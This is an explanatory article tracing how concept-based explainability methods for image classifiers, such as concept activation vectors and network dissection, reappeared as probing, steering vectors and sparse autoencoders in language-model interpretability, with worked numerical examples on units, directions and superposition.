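# How concept-based explainability reappeared in language-model interpretability

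## Two research lines and the vocabulary they share

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. This research is needed because engineers choose a network's design and training procedure but don't write its rules. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and a person can learn very little by reading those numbers.

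One way to explain a neural network is to search inside it for properties that people already have words for, such as "striped" in an image classifier or "positive sentiment" in a language model. Between about 2016 and 2022, researchers studying image classifiers and word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) worked out how to find such properties, test whether they matter to the output, remove them, discover ones nobody had thought to look for, and name them. The work on image classifiers is called concept-based explainability. From 2022 on, researchers studying large language models began using much the same methods, usually under other names, and many of them call their field mechanistic interpretability. Both lines of research use the same few geometric ideas.

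### Activation vectors, units and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers. For a particular input, that list is the layer's activation vector, and each position in it is a unit. Many papers use the word "neuron" instead, including *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history of methods that intervene on networks to explain them. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that appears in many of these studies, has 256 units, and layers in large language models have thousands.

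As a simplified example, suppose a layer has three units, and three photographs produce the invented activation vectors below. Only the photograph of the zebra shows stripes.

| Photograph | Activation vector | Dot product with (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (3, 1, 2) | 3.4 | 0.91 |
| Brown horse | (3, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Gravel path | (0, 1, 2) | 1.6 | 0.72 |

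No single unit picks out the zebra. The first unit has the same value for the horse, the third has the same value for the gravel, and the second never changes. A mixture of units does better. Take 0.6 of the first, none of the second and 0.8 of the third, and write the recipe as a vector, (0.6, 0, 0.8). This is a direction: an arrow in the three-dimensional space where the photographs are points. To score a photograph on it, multiply the matching entries and add up the results, which for the zebra gives 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. That sum is the dot product. Any cut-off between 1.8 and 3.4 now separates the zebra from the other two. (A single unit is a direction too, incidentally. The first one is the arrow (1, 0, 0).)

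The arrow in the example has length 1, so the dot product measures how far a photograph's vector extends along it. Dividing by the length of the photograph's vector gives the cosine similarity in the last column, which depends only on the angle between the two. The choice of measure can change the order of the photographs, as it does for the horse and the gravel. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, sorted photographs by cosine similarity, while Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, scored the internal states of language models with the plain dot product.

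The definition of the activation vector also varies. In a convolutional image network, each unit, or channel, is a detector that the network slides across the image, so it produces a map of values rather than a single number. Kim and colleagues flattened all the maps in a layer into one long vector. A language model produces a separate vector at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher has to choose a position in the text. Zou and colleagues used the last token by default, because that is where the model is about to make its prediction.

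### Concepts, probes and the linear assumption

In most of this work, a concept is a property that people can name and that a researcher defines with examples. To define "curly", Kim and colleagues suggest collecting pictures of curly hairstyles and textures. In some of their experiments, about 30 images from a search engine were enough, and the concept did not have to be among the labels that the network had learned to predict. However, the examples may share more than the word suggests. When the same team derived a direction from pictures of "CEO" and used it to rank photographs of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO pictures showed people in suits.

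Some authors use "concept" more broadly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units for which no human description exists. The older and newer methods share the narrower sense, at least when someone starts with a concept and looks for it.

The standard tool for finding a concept in a layer is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from activation vectors. Most probes are linear, with one weight per unit and a cut-off. The one in the toy example has weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a cut-off of 2.5, and anything that scores above the cut-off counts as striped. The points that score exactly 2.5 form a plane. The weight vector is perpendicular to that plane and is called its normal. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish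 the activations of concept examples from those of random counterexamples, and named the normal to its boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV. A CAV is therefore the weight vector of a linear probe, treated as a direction. A probe that predicts the concept accurately shows that the layer contains information about it, but the network may not use that information.

All of this assumes that "striped" corresponds to a direction. Kim and colleagues made this assumption openly, describing interpretation as a translation from the network's vector space into a space of human concepts. They chose to make the translation linear and acknowledged that it could fail for some inputs. Three years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the stronger claim in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, though they labelled it speculative.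 Researchers now call the idea the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which this holds for only some concepts.

The hypothesis also has two parts, one about reading and one about writing. For reading, the score along the direction should track how strongly the concept is present. For writing, adding the direction to the activations should change the network's behaviour accordingly. In the toy example, adding (0.6, 0, 0.8) to the zebra's vector gives (3.6, 1, 2.8), which raises the score from 3.4 to 4.4. This increase follows from arithmetic, but only an experiment on the network can establish whether the later layers respond as if the animal had more stripes.

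Barez and colleagues think the evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis. Linear probes succeed across many models and concepts, and adding single directions changes what language models write. As evidence against the strong version, they list representations that depend on nonlinear transformations or spread over several interacting subspaces. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. The favourable evidence should count for less, because most of it comes from methods that can only find directions. Their success shows that a direction works for a given concept, not that the network represents the concept as a direction.

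Measuring or removing one named concept requires only that the weak version hold for that concept. Dictionary learning requires something closer to the strong version, because it represents the entire activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions.

"Feature" varies in meaning more than any other word in the vocabulary. In the older explainability papers, it often means a part of the input, such as a pixel. Olah and colleagues used it to mean a direction in a layer. Barez and colleagues use it for any geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. In work on dictionary learning, a feature is one entry of the learned dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each input. This last sense is the useful one for comparing methods.

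### Where the methods come from

Concept-based explainability developed around image classifiers, when the usual explanation of a classifier's decision was a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. Kim and colleagues objected that each map explains only one image, so a person has to inspect many of them to conclude anything about a whole class, and that users can't choose which concepts the maps pick up. Their method lets the user choose a concept and gives one number for how sensitive a whole class is to it, such as how sensitive "zebra" is to "striped", without retraining the network. They tested it on two widely used image classifiers and on a model that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A few months earlier, in *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had started with the network's units and checked each one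 against a large collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Another branch of the field builds the concepts in during training. Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, have to route their computation through a layer of concepts that people specified beforehand.

Natural language processing had its own interpretability tradition, centred on probing. The first studies, around 2015 and 2016, tested whether a classifier could recover parts of speech, sentence length or grammatical structure from word embeddings and from the internal states of translation systems. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's communities, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) date the first workshop for this research to 2018 and report that the discipline's main conference had an interpretability track by 2020. Critics soon found that, without careful experimental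 design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, which cast doubt on probe accuracy as a measure of what a network has learned. Mueller and colleagues add that the early studies lacked consistent baselines and seldom checked their claims by intervening on the network. Some researchers did intervene, though, including a group that used a probe's gradients to alter a model's activations in 2018.

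The name "mechanistic interpretability" comes from Chris Olah, who, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, used it from 2020 on to distinguish his approach from saliency maps. He and his colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to recover a network's algorithm from its weights, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program into readable source code. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their essay *Zoom In* describes units that respond to curves at particular angles, and a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called the latter kind polysemantic. In the same essay, they already suspected that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has units, which they called "superposition". They turned to language models in 2021, after several of the group had left for Anthropic. The first paper in their series, the Transformer Circuits Thread,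 is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which the series index dates to December 2021. Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

It has been unclear ever since which work counts as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues require that a method examine a model's internals and make causal claims based on interventions. By that standard, only reading a concept off a direction is concept-based work, while adding the same direction to the model's activations during a run is mechanistic work. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the label often refers to a community. Some language-processing researchers accused newcomers in that community of reinventing existing tools. Zou and colleagues, who introduced the term "reading vector", presented their approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, arguing that neurons and circuits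 are the wrong level at which to study complex behaviour.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, classify mechanistic interpretability as one programme within explainable AI but say that it developed separately from the other methods, with most of its early research on blogs and forums. In Web of Science, they found 960 works from 2024 under "interpretable machine learning" and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning". These counts badly understate the newer field, because the database does not index forum posts and many relevant papers do not contain the term. A researcher in either field who searched by keyword could therefore easily have missed most of the other field's earlier work.

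### Old names and new names

The following table pairs terms for similar operations. Each year is the publication date of an early, well-known paper that uses the term, though not necessarily the first. Pairing two terms does not imply that one came from the other.

| Older name | Year | Newer name | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector (CAV) | 2017 | Steering vector; reading vector | 2022; 2023 |
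| Debiasing by projection | 2016 | Directional ablation | 2024 |
| Concept extraction | 2019 | Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features | 2023 |
| Unit labelling | 2017 | Automated feature labelling | 2023 |

A reading vector is a direction that measures a concept in a language model's activations, and a steering vector is one that researchers add to the activations to change the output. Debiasing by projection removes the component of word embeddings that lies along a particular direction, such as gender, and directional ablation does the same to a language model's activations as the model runs. Concept extraction and sparse autoencoders both look for concepts without labels. Concept extraction groups similar pieces of images by their activations, while a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few learned directions. Unit labelling matches single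 units to concepts from a fixed list, whereas in automated feature labelling a language model typically writes the description.

Two methods with similar names are not necessarily the same. Kim and colleagues obtain a CAV by training a classifier on labelled examples. Zou and colleagues usually obtain a reading vector without labels, by pairing up activations, subtracting one from the other and taking the direction along which the differences vary most. Both methods produce a direction and a way to score inputs along it, and judging how much the difference in derivation matters requires comparing the procedures for each pair of terms. A name can also be newer than the technique it refers to. Zou and colleagues listed the subtraction behind directional ablation in 2023, under the name "projection".

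By 2019, researchers who probed language models knew that random embeddings could produce impressive results. A history of the two research lines should also establish which known errors later researchers avoided and which they repeated and then corrected. Similar results alone don't show that the later researchers had read the earlier papers, because both groups could draw on the same older work. Sparse autoencoders, for example, build on sparse coding research that goes back to the 1990s, well before anyone had extracted a concept from an image classifier.

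## Choosing between single units and directions

A researcher looking for a concept in a layer has to decide whether to inspect single units or directions. A layer has a limited number of units but infinitely many directions, so inspecting only the units makes sense if there is something special about them. Early work on visualising networks assumed there was. For each unit, researchers collected the images that activated it most and looked for what those images had in common.

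In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions. For each random direction, they picked out the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot products with it. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in the individual units. But they judged how alike the images were by eye, from a short row of top images for each direction.

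### Counting concept detectors

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, replaces this judgement with a score. It relies on Broden, a collection that merges several labelled image sets and covers 1,197 concepts. For most of them, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
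2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images, and use it as the threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is called intersection over union.

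A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. The layer's result is the number of different concepts its units detect, so two dog detectors count once.

The cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 160 pixels are in both groups. The score is 160 / 3,840, or just under 0.042, and the unit passes as a lamp detector even though 84% of the pixels it marks show something else. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels. Among the units in AlexNet's fifth layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden scores badly even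 if its meaning is clear.

Bau and colleagues used this count to repeat the comparison between units and random directions. They took the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all 256. The count fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

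This can happen without any loss of information. Suppose one unit detects beds, another detects lamps, and we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees. The first new unit's value is the sum of the old values divided by 1.41, and the second's is the lamp value minus the bed value, divided by 1.41.

| What the image patch shows | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Bed only | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
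| Lamp only | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Bed and lamp | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original units mark exactly the right patches, and each scores 1 for its concept. The first rotated unit marks three patches, of which two contain a bed and two contain a lamp, so it scores 0.67 for each concept. The second marks the lamp only when there is no bed beside it, and scores 0.5 for "lamp". But subtracting the second rotated value from the first and dividing by 1.41 recovers the original bed value in every row. With 256 units the mixing is far worse, because a random rotation gives each old unit a typical weight of only 1/16 in each new one.

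A later layer can undo the rotation in the same way, so the network can still do its task. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the layers below unchanged, and to 51.7% with their output rotated. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

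Their examples suggest why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. In the rotated layer, the top images for the best "head" direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower than a single unit over the whole collection. A handful of top images can make almost any direction look meaningful. However, the rotation test shows only that units are better than random directions, and researchers looking for a concept can choose a direction deliberately.

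### Combining units on purpose

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with directions chosen for each concept. They used Broden again and learned one weight for each filter, their word for a unit in an image network. To decide whether an image contained a concept, they averaged each filter's map and trained a linear probe on the averages. To mark where the concept was, they turned each map into on-or-off values, as Network Dissection does, then learned how much weight to give each one.

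In AlexNet's fifth layer, the learned combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter at detecting the concept in an image for 88.1% of concepts, and at locating it for 75.7%. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero, and a well-trained combination should rarely do worse. Most of the failures seem to come from poor training, since 103 of the 133 detection failures were for concepts with at most 20 positive examples.

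Fong and Vedaldi found that even for colours, combinations of filters did up to four times as well as individual filters. When they restricted the number of filters, performance at locating concepts peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detection, most categories stopped improving by about 50 of the layer's 256 filters. Most concepts therefore need several filters, but far fewer than the whole layer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses this range of options, with one filter, 16 filters and all filters as its baselines.

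Fong and Vedaldi also looked at cases where one filter served several concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, which people might well regard as a single concept that Broden lacks. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were the best for at least 20 concepts when locating and at least 30 when detecting. Some sharing was unavoidable in that layer because there were roughly 11 concepts per filter for locating and 19 for detecting.

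These results are consistent with the rotation experiment. A filter that located a concept well on its own usually received a large weight in the combination, and by the fifth layer this correlation was significant for 82% of concepts. The original axes are therefore good places to start, although the best direction for most concepts doesn't align with any of them. A score pooled over the whole collection also hides how often a single filter fails on individual images. For many images that contained a dog, the best dog filter marked none of the dog's pixels.

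### Removing selective units

A unit that cleanly detects a concept may still contribute little to the network's performance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much performance dropped. They compared the drop with the unit's class selectivity, which is the difference between its mean activation for the class that activates it most and its mean for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two means. A unit that averages 3 on its most activating class and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5.

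A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network for small photographs, where early layers accounted for nearly all of the negative relationship. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorise random labels depended more on single units than networks trained on true labels. They warned that methods based on highly selective units might be misleading.

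However, they measured selectivity for classes and acknowledged that they hadn't measured it for features. A unit that detects beds may respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, and so be only moderately selective for any one of them. They also measured the damage over all classes together.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing units affected each class separately. When they removed a unit that appeared to detect beds from an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Overall accuracy could hardly reflect such a loss, since even a drop of 23 percentage points in one class lowers an average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points. More than half the units in the fifth layer, when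 removed, lowered accuracy by more than 10% in at least one class. Picking the worst of 365 classes will exaggerate any unit's importance somewhat, but the classes with the largest drops matched what the units appeared to detect. When the ten most important units for a class were removed, it lost more than 40% of its accuracy on average, while removing random units had almost no effect.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the original finding about overall accuracy and argued that both results were right. Each selective unit matters to a few classes. This supports inspecting selective units, but doesn't show that they are the only or best way to describe what the layer contains.

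### Sentiment neurons and mixed neurons

Language-model researchers also found a single meaningful unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence and updates a running state of 4,096 units, to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. When they trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, one unit stood out. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096.

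The team could use this single unit both to measure sentiment and to control it in the text the model wrote. Fixing the unit's value at 1 produced positive reviews and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones, although some of the negative reviews still contained a kind sentence.

Researchers found single units for grammatical number as well as for sentiment. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes a search for units that track whether a subject is singular or plural, information a model needs to choose between "is" and "are" several words later. The researchers removed each unit in turn. Removing either of two units cut performance by more than 10% in various conditions, and these were the only units whose removal consistently reduced the model to guessing in the harder sentences, where a noun of the other number came between subject and verb.

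Other units could not be described this way. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) showed that many units in the upper layers of an image network seemed to represent a mixture of different things. Attempts to generate the image that most activated one unit kept producing a yellow dog merged with a bathtub. Such units, which Olah and colleagues later called polysemantic, undermine the approach of explaining a network one unit at a time. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives them as one of the main reasons for preferring directions. Vision researchers who relied on single units knew that they needed interpretable ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) states that dissection relies on such units emerging during training.

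### Superposition as a reason for the mixing

By this point researchers knew that some units responded to a single concept and others didn't, but they had no good explanation for the difference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed one and demonstrated it in a small network. The network receives five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, and must compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct the original five. A final step, called a ReLU, replaces any negative result with zero. Some features are more important than others, meaning that training penalizes errors on them more heavily.

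The team varied how sparse the features were, or how often each one was absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Five features fit into two dimensions because their directions overlap, which is the superposition that Olah and colleagues had suspected.

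The pentagon example shows why sparsity matters. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, scoring the activation vector along the five directions gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative scores, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31s. If the first and third features are present together, each scores only 0.19, while the second feature, which lies between them and is absent, scores 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU would then remove the two features that are present and keep the one that is absent.

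If five features are each independently absent from 90% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs. If each is absent from half of inputs, that figure rises to 81%. Rare features can therefore share dimensions with much less interference than common ones.

Polysemantic units follow from the same geometry. At most one corner of a pentagon can lie on an axis, so each of the two units responds to at least four of the five features. Interference is less of a problem in larger layers. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*, and features interfere less the closer their directions are to perpendicular.

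Part of this argument already existed in the vision work. Fong and Vedaldi had pointed out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than a network may need concepts, and had inferred that concepts must be spread over combinations of channels. Combining channels doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. If every concept needs a direction perpendicular to all the others, 256 units still have room for only 256 concepts, whichever way the axes point. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network could exceed that limit, what it pays in interference and under what conditions the trade is worthwhile. They didn't claim that the idea was new. They cited earlier speculation in interpretability and related work in neuroscience and on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. (Bau and colleagues had used the word "entanglement" for mixed representations,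 and researchers have since disputed whether "superposition" names anything different.)

The sentiment neuron fits the account well. In a model trained only on product reviews, sentiment helps predict the text and is present in nearly every input, so it should get a dimension to itself. But that is an explanation after the fact. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) checks the account more directly, using toy models with 1,000 features to store. The more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Most lengths were close to either 1 or 0, so the models generally either stored a feature or dropped it. Changing the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the degree of superposition.

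Unlike real networks, toy models have a known list of features, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear which of their results would generalise. An earlier result from a real network is consistent with theirs. The extended dissection study tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units, and many more concepts acquired a detector, while accuracy hardly changed. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further gain. Widening a layer should reduce the need for concepts to share units, but it also creates more chances for a unit to match a label by luck.

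### Why the residual stream has no special axes

Superposition explains why features may be unable to line up with units. Elhage and colleagues also asked when features would tend to line up with units at all. In a layer that applies a function such as the ReLU to each coordinate separately, the axes are special, because rotating the activations before the function gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. They call such axes a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with units but doesn't guarantee it. The convolutional layers of image networks and the MLP layers of transformers both have a privileged basis.

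The design of a transformer's residual stream doesn't favour any one set of axes. The stream is the vector that the transformer keeps for each token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it by matrix multiplication. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices on either side to compensate would change the coordinates but not the network's behaviour. Training might still favour some coordinates for other reasons, but researchers have no grounds for expecting this in advance. The case for directions is therefore stronger in the residual stream, where much of the work on reading and steering concepts takes place, than it was in AlexNet, even without superposition.

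Szegedy and colleagues had made the same point about word embeddings in 2013. They wrote that such vectors work equally well after a rotation, so their individual units are unlikely to carry meaning. Two vision groups later found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, could weaken the special status of the axes. In the extended dissection study, it sharply reduced the number of concept detectors, and the researchers guessed that it made the axes easier to rotate. Morcos and colleagues found that it made units less selective for single classes while increasing the information they carried about classes in general. The 2022 argument brought these observations under one rule, which a researcher can apply by looking at a network's design.

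*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, represents sentiment along a single direction of the residual stream. Some individual MLP neurons write strongly to that direction, and a few have recognisable functions. One responds to phrases such as "however" after something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction like "didn't". The paper calls these examples anecdotal, but they suggest that individual units do some of the computing and a direction carries the result.

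*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) provides similar evidence for emotions. It ranked the MLP neurons in each layer of a language model by their importance to a given emotion, set the top few to zero, and measured how far the residual stream still pointed along that emotion's direction. Removing two to four neurons per layer caused a steep drop, and removing up to 128 added little. So a small set of units can account for much of what reaches a direction. However, the test measured only the score on the direction, which is weaker evidence than a change in what the model writes, and a few neurons in every layer add up to a sizeable number across a whole model.

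Recent vision research has also turned to learned directions. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to give the image model DINO and CLIP's image and text models a shared set of 8,192 features. It scored 0.80 on a measure of whether the same feature stands for the same concept in each model, compared with 0.22 for an earlier method. Both methods learn their directions, so the gap is not evidence against using the models' own units.

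Single units still have one practical advantage over directions. As Mueller and colleagues note, a researcher can intervene on every unit in a network in turn without adding anything to the model, while finding a direction that doesn't align with a single unit requires an additional tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder. That tool has its own training data and can introduce its own errors.

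## Finding a concept's direction from labelled examples

Researchers calculate a direction for a concept such as "striped" or "true" from a model's activations on labelled examples. Most train a classifier and use its weights, subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it, or pair the examples and find the direction along which the pairs differ most. These methods can give quite different directions from the same examples, and the direction that detects a concept most accurately may work poorly when added to a model's activations.

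### Three recipes

To compute a concept activation vector (CAV), Kim and colleagues label each concept example *t* = +1 and each counterexample *t* = −1. The usual classifier, a linear support vector machine, takes their activation vectors *a* and finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

average of max(0, 1 − *t*(*w*·*a* + *b*)) + λ‖*w*‖

The maximum is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The penalty λ‖*w*‖ discourages large weights. The CAV is *w*, often scaled to length 1. Another common method is logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the labels most probable.

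Kim and colleagues also offer a "relative" version, which replaces the random counterexamples for "striped" with dotted and meshed textures. The resulting direction separates stripes from other textures, whereas the ordinary one separates stripes from pictures in general and may partly represent texture. The method works at any layer, and in a convolutional layer the classifier's input includes the activations at every position in the image.

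The difference of means requires no training. With μ₊ for the mean activation of the concept examples and μ₋ for that of the counterexamples, the direction is

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

Martin proposed this way of computing CAVs in 2019, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used it on language models to look for a direction that represents whether a statement is true. The examples were true statements written to a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the contrast set was false statements from the same template.

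They ran an experiment to choose where to read the activations. They gave the model two prompts, one ending with the claim that Toronto is in Canada and the other with the claim that Chicago is. They then copied the activation at a single layer and token from the run with the true claim into the run with the false one, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Some influential positions were at the city's name, and some were at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The rest were at the last word of the claim and the full stop after it, where the model seemed to have summed up the claim. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, they read layer 15 at the full stop.

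Zou and colleagues get their reading vectors from pairs. To find a concept such as happiness, they put each text into a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in it and that stops just before the answer. To find a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same text under an instruction that calls for the behaviour and under one that doesn't, and read the activations at every token of the response. The reading vector is the first principal component of the differences *d* within pairs, the unit vector *v* for which

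variance of *v*·*d*

is as large as possible. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. This step doesn't use labels, but a principal component is a line with two ends, so the team needs a few labelled examples to decide which end means "happy", and uses them to choose the layer as well.

The order of subtraction matters because principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average of the data. If every difference ran from "not honest" to "honest", this step would remove the shift the researcher was looking for. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse every other difference, which brings the average close to zero. The variance along *v* is then the squared length of the average honest-minus-dishonest shift along *v*, plus the variance along *v* of everything else that differs within pairs. The first principal component maximises this sum, so it can be pulled away from the average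 shift by other differences within pairs. Zou and colleagues report that the method works better when the members of a pair are alike in everything except the concept, as one would expect from this formula.

### How correlated noise tilts the direction

Suppose a layer has two units. Their activations average (0, 0) on inputs without the concept and (2, 0) on inputs with it, so the concept raises the first unit by 2 and doesn't affect the second. Activations within each group also vary for unrelated reasons. This noise has a variance of 1 in each unit and a covariance of 0.8 between them, so the two units tend to rise and fall together.

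The difference of means is (2, 0). The best linear classifier has weights (1, *c*), with *c* chosen to separate the groups most cleanly. The concept has no effect on the second unit, so it raises the score by 2 for any *c*. Within each group, the variance of the score is 1 + 1.6*c* + *c*². This is smallest at *c* = −0.8, where it is 0.36, compared with 1 at *c* = 0. The best classifier therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means.

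The concept doesn't affect the second unit, but the classifier gives that unit a large weight because it helps to estimate the noise in the first. Suppose two inputs both have 1.5 on the first unit. If one also has 1.5 on the second unit, its high value on the first is probably noise, and its score is 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.3. If the other has 0 on the second unit, noise is a less likely explanation, and its score stays at 1.5. With a cut-off of 1, halfway between the group averages, the classifier accepts only the input with 0 on the second unit.

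The table compares the methods, assuming normally distributed noise and two equally common groups. In the paired method, each pair has one input with the concept and one without.

| Recipe | Direction (length 1) | Angle from the difference of means | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° | 95% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Principal component, unrelated pairs | (0.94, 0.33) | 19°, the other way | 78% |
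| Principal component, pairs with identical noise | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |

The classifier's direction tilts away from the noise, while the principal component of unrelated pairs tilts towards it, because a principal component follows the largest variance, whatever its source. Perfectly matched pairs solve the problem because subtraction removes the noise.

The ranking changes if the aim is to alter an input. Turning the average input without the concept into the average input with it takes a shift of (2, 0), which is the difference of means. Moving along the classifier's direction until its score has risen by 2 gives a shift of (1.22, −0.98) instead. The result gets the same score as the average input with the concept, but the first unit has moved only 61% of the way, and the second has moved by almost a full standard deviation even though the concept never affects it.

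If the noise covariance were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the angle would be only 11 degrees, and with no covariance the classifier and the difference of means would give the same direction.

### Filters and patterns in brain research

Brain researchers dealt with this problem before anyone had trained a CAV. They often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, and a sensor can get a large weight without picking up the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explained why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguished between a filter, the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the recordings, and a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each recording. In the two-unit example, (1, −0.8) is the filter and (1, 0) is the pattern.

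*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives an extreme case in which one measurement is the quantity of interest minus some noise and another is the noise alone. Adding them gives the quantity exactly, so the best filter weights them equally, even though the second measurement has nothing to do with the quantity.

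Whether a researcher needs a pattern or a filter depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates and therefore needs a pattern. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate by brain activity mainly needs accurate detection, so a filter is better.

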